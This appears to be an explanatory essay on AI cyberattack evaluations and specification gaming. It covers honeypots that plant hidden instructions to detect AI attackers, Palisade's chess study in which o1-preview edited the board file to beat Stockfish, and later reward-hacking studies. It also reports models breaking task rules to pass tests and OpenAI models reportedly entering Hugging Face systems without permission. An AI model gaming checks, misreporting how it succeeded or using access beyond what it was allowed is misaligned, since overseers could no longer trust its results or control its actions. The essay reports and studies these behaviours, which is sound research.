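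The elicitation problem makes low scores hard to interpret, but high scores can also be misleading if the test was easier than its designers intended. As Thesis9 noted, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and nobody was defending the simulated network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. The result is good evidence that the model can find its own route through a fairly well-secured network, but weaker evidence that it could do the same at a company whose security staff would notice five hours of probing.

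Other tests show large improvements on all but the hardest targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular measured how often models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top tier. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal. OODA Loop quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra is its first model to meet that threshold.

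### Looking for AI attackers on the internet

The results so far show what agents can do when researchers tell them to hack, but not how often criminals use them. To replace speculation about this with data, Volkov and his colleague Reworr, who publishes under that single name, set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that attract attackers and record what they do (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The servers accepted logins over SSH, the standard way to control a server remotely. Reworr and Volkov placed them at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave some of them names that suggested government or defence systems, and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find targets.

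To pick out AI agents, the researchers hid instructions in the text that an attacker sees after connecting. In one message, they asked any language model reading it to enter a meaningless command, "cat8193", before continuing its task. In another, they said a secret command needed the name of the first US president as its key. An ordinary attack script cannot read English, so it ignores such messages. If an attacker obeyed, the researchers then asked it to reveal its original instructions.

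A curious person could also follow the instructions, so the second test was speed. In Palisade's trials, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary scripts reply just as fast as AI agents, so to be identified as an AI agent, an attacker had to both understand the message and answer faster than a person could.

In about three months the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, 8 of them from possible AI agents. Some of the eight were probably false positives. One attacker obeyed the hidden instructions but often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought this was more likely a person than a slow agent. Another session passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds.

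The one-in-a-million figure is a share of attempts, not of attackers. A simple script may try thousands of passwords, so it can add far more attempts than an agent that logs in once. The method also misses any agent that ignores the hidden message, and any attack where a person gets help from AI but types the commands. Reworr and Volkov acknowledged that their servers covered only a small part of the internet and that skilled attackers might go after more valuable targets.

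Later events support that last concern. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study AI policy and security, report that by early 2026 the project had logged over 21 million attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. The rate had fallen since the first three months. Yet in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Attackers who choose their targets have little reason to visit an unknown server with a weak password, so the honeypots could provide almost no evidence about this kind of campaign.

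More ordinary attackers began using AI agents in the second half of 2026. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using free hacking frameworks with cheap open models. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. According to the agency, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and were noisy enough to detect easily, but they worked faster and more cheaply than people without such tools. So far, AI seems to have increased the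 number of common attacks, a more modest change than the test results alone might suggest.

The honeypot's main weakness is that developers increasingly train models to reject hidden instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (November 2026) addressed this in *Say Shibboleth* by building decoy services that make an attacker supply revealing information before it can proceed. For example, a service may require a written explanation before it hands over a password. The way an agent writes this explanation helps to identify the model behind it, even if the agent gives a false name. The team picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time by combining the names agents gave with their writing style.

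Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used decoys for defence. An AI system studied a web application in advance and planted fake pages and passwords in it. When an attacker touched a decoy, or tried an attack at a point marked in advance as risky, the defence sent all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Artex broke into 15 of 20 applications without the decoys and none with them, although its attacks often worked on the copies. The team had not used these 20 applications in designing the defence. The experiment treated each attacker as a single identifiable visitor, but on the open internet an attacker that changed its address would look like a new visitor and could start again on the real application.

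## The chess study and the dispute over whether the models cheated

In Palisade's chess study, researchers told models only to win and watched how the models went about it. This differed from Palisade's hacking tests, in which researchers told agents to break into something and measured how well they did. Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish published the chess study in February 2025 as *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, with Volkov leading the work. The result spread widely, as did an argument about whether "cheating" and "hacking" were fair words for the models' behaviour.

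### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its author did not intend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recounts the standard example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for picking up power-ups on the way, so it drove in circles collecting them. DeepMind (2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over.

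The boat got the high score its designers had asked for, so it did not make an error in the usual sense. Nor did it cheat, because cheating means breaking a rule that binds the player, and nobody had given it a rule about finishing. Malice requires a wish to harm someone, which a program that simple cannot have. Some acts are both specification gaming and cheating, so showing that a model did one does not establish whether it did the other.

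*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the task's evaluation and the developers or users did not intend it. In the chess study, editing the board could clearly produce a win, but people disagree about whether the task ruled it out.

Unlike the boat program, whose only information about racing was its reward, a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about chess and can usually tell what people mean by winning a game.

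### What the models did

The researchers set seven models against Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person or any of the models. Fortune (2025) reports that the models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer. The shell also let them read and change files. According to TIME, each model had a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before a move.

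In one game, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was losing to the chess engine Stockfish. It wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. This made Stockfish resign, because it did so once it calculated that it was 500 centipawns (roughly five pawns) behind, according to a Chess.com article reposted by Sportsermon. BGR reports that o1-preview also tried to replace Stockfish with a dummy program, and to run its own copy of Stockfish to get moves from it.

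MIT Technology Review reported that o1-preview tried to tamper in 45 of 122 games, or 37%, and won seven. TIME reported the same percentage. BGR instead reported 52 games with tampering and 71 without, which would be 42%. o1-preview lost all 71 games it played normally.

The reports also differ on how often DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tried to tamper. TIME says 11% of the time, while MIT Technology Review says 11 of 74 games, which is 15%. One of them may have mistaken a count for a percentage. The difference matters little, because 11 in 74 is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 25%. On either figure, R1 tried to tamper much less often than o1-preview, and it never won.

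None of the other five models tampered without a hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so when the researchers nudged them, for example by describing Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". Sportsermon reports that with these nudges, both models went from almost never tampering to tampering in more than two thirds of games. The wording steers a model away from ordinary play, so those runs are evidence of what the models can do but only weak evidence of what they tend to do. OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, did not tamper at all.

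The 37% figure leaves out some early runs. The Decoder had reported that o1-preview tampered in all five of its first test games. Volkov told TIME that the preliminary rates were higher and that the team excluded them because the rate later dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's guardrails. If the true rate had been 37% all along, the chance of tampering in all five games would have been about 0.7% (0.37⁵), so something probably changed, either in OpenAI's model or in Palisade's setup. Excluding the early runs lowered the published rate, which counts against the suspicion that Palisade chose its data to make the result more dramatic.

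Volkov also thought the study underestimated R1. The model had suddenly become popular, its service was unstable, and the researchers could not give it as much time to think as they gave o1-preview. Ladish called all the numbers approximate, because companies change their models without telling users.

Palisade Research later repeated the experiment with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and reported a larger effect. In its fundraising appeal, Palisade names "o1" as the model that tampered in the original study, but that model was o1-preview. Its more capable successor, o1, did not tamper.

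### The objection

Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* concluded from the study that AI can already develop "manipulative and deceptive strategies without any human input". That goes well beyond the result, because o1-preview wrote its plan in a scratchpad the researchers could read, and editing a file deceives no one unless the model then hides the edit.

Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, as saying that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and call it a cheat for using the moves open to it. Those moves included rewriting the board. On this view, a likelier explanation is that nobody had properly told the models to stick to legal chess moves.

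A commenter called 1a3orn made a more detailed case in the discussion under Palisade's fundraising appeal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To most people, "hacking" a game means getting into something forbidden, breaking its security, or taking an advantage that the contest does not allow.
2. The instructions established none of this. They told the models to win and to look around, and the models already had the files. There was no security to break, and no mention of a tournament or a test of chess skill.
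3. Editing the file was therefore a reasonable way to carry out the task.
4. The result is evidence of vague instructions, so it gives no reason to expect the models to be untrustworthy elsewhere.

Bergstrom thinks the word "cheating" treats a machine too much like a person, while 1a3orn wants to treat it like a person and thinks nobody would call a person in the same position a cheat. 1a3orn also accepts that the models may know which actions count as cheating in an ordinary game.

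### Three test cases

1a3orn supported this with examples, including one in which a programmer edits a game file to put Stockfish far behind and check that it resigns. Nobody would call this cheating. The example shows that editing a file is not wrong in itself, but the programmer's purpose makes the edit the obvious thing to do, whereas the models had only an instruction to win. Ladish accepted that such cases exist but said they are rare compared with games played under the standard rules.

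Another example involves a person locked in a small room whose door opens only when a chess engine loses. If the prisoner edits the game file to get out, it would be unfair to tell the world that the prisoner cheats at chess. But the prisoner has a strong reason to leave and owes the captor nothing, while the models were working for whoever gave them the task. A closer comparison would be an assistant whose employer asks for a win against Stockfish. The employer may be amused or annoyed if the assistant edits the board and says so, but is misled if the assistant reports only that the game is won. A follow-up study could distinguish these cases by checking what a model tells the user about how it won.

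The most useful example is about landscapers whose employer waves an arm at some scattered branches and tells them to clear up the mess. If they also demolish a spotless white gazebo nearby, the employer has reason to worry about them. If the nearby object is instead an unlabelled sculpture made of branches and they clear it away, the employer has learned only to give better instructions.

Everybody knows the rules of chess, including the models, which supports the view that they knowingly cheated. But the files were open and the models were invited to look around, so they may not have realised that using the files to win was off limits. o1-preview's scratchpad tips the balance somewhat towards cheating, because the model remarked that its task was to win, and not necessarily to win fairly, which indicates that it had noticed the difference. That one transcript does not show what happened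 in the other games.

### The replies

One commenter replied that ambiguity is no defence, because specification gaming means exploiting a badly specified task. This is a good defence of the paper's title, but not of the word "cheating", and 1a3orn answered that if the instructions are bad enough, the result shows only how bad they were. The commenter then took a more modest position: the study is interesting because its instructions are close to the point where they become too vague for current models to follow as intended. The commenter added that careless instructions can cause specification gaming, but that it is not very hard to prevent in most low-stakes tasks.

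Ladish's best reply was that models given the same prompt behaved differently. If the instructions had plainly invited tampering, one would expect most capable models to tamper, and most did not. Some may have lacked the skill. According to the Chess.com article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, some programs could not work out how to cheat. But lack of skill is unlikely to explain the behaviour of o1, which was more capable than o1-preview, or of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tampered readily after a nudge. The models must have differed in how they interpreted the task or in how much weight they gave the usual rules. 1a3orn's account does not explain this difference. Neither does Palisade's, since OpenAI may have trained o1 to be more scrupulous in general or may only have patched this one behaviour.

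Other commenters defended the experiment as realistic because they expected many people to give AI agents a command line and tell them not to stop no matter what. One had given that instruction several times. One reason to have a language model play chess through a shell is to measure how well it plays, and a model that edits the board would spoil the measurement, though another commenter thought the tester would notice such suspiciously short games. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also uses the word "cheat" for models that exploit loopholes in evaluations, without suggesting malice.

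Another complaint was that the prompt hinted that the model should look around. Ladish said the team had tried several versions of the prompt, including one without that hint, and a commenter pointed out that o3 still tampered under weaker wording. The hint is therefore a poor explanation of o3's behaviour, but whether the models cheated remains ambiguous, because even without the hint a model has access to the files and an order to win.

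1a3orn also argued that the test was rigged, since tampering was the only realistic way to win and any model clever enough to win would earn the label. But the models did not have to win. They could play on and lose, as o1-preview did in most of its games, or tell the user that they could not do the task.

The most useful test would have been a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. Ladish asked 1a3orn to predict what o1 or o3 would do if told not to cheat, but 1a3orn discussed the meaning of cheating and made no prediction. Ladish said Palisade would probably try such a prompt in future, so it had no result to offer yet. 1a3orn's explanation would look much better if the models had stopped tampering once the instructions forbade it, while continued tampering would have made the word "cheating" hard to dispute.

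### What happens when the rules are clear

Later research, mostly on programming tasks, suggests that explicit rules often help but do not reliably stop the behaviour. Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, cites 2025 results from the AI evaluator METR. With the original prompt, a model gamed the task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. The round percentages suggest small samples, so the rise may be chance, but the instructions clearly did not stop the model from gaming this task.

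Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues dismissed the chess experiment as a single toy setting and, in May 2026, ran a broader study with eight settings of their own. In one, an agent has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and a script checks only the format of the answers. The agent games the task if it invents a summary for the empty file. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that does not count. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

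The study also tested the hypothesis behind Palisade's experiment, that reinforcement learning makes models pursue a goal relentlessly. The chess study could not test this well, because o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their reasoning training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models, each a model before and after such training. One pair was DeepSeek V3 and R1, and R1 had also tampered in the chess study. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger on programming tasks than on the others. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since some of the models without this training could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

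Making a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling models not to use a particular loophole nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but reduced it much less in the programming settings, and a real user would often not know which loophole to forbid. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be ambiguous, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely took the loophole. Ladish made the same argument about chess, but it is stronger here because it draws on eight settings instead of one.

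Rogero also describes an incident that would meet 1a3orn's conditions for hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. The models had no permission to enter the site's systems. The incident weakens the claim that such behaviour appears only when a tester leaves the files open, though it doesn't make the chess prompt any clearer.

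*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on explicit rules, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that added a special case to pass the faulty test therefore broke a stated rule when it could have stopped and explained the problem.

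In the main model Vaid tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. This partly supports 1a3orn, because a small cue about what counts as success greatly changed the agents' behaviour. But the agents who followed the cue still broke a rule that was in their instructions.

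Cheating then spread between agents. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. One reason may be that the record still showed them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating to 20% if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% still cheated if the record had marked it as accepted.

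Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The rule was explicit and every agent could take the honest option, so an ambiguous prompt cannot explain why other models broke the rule.
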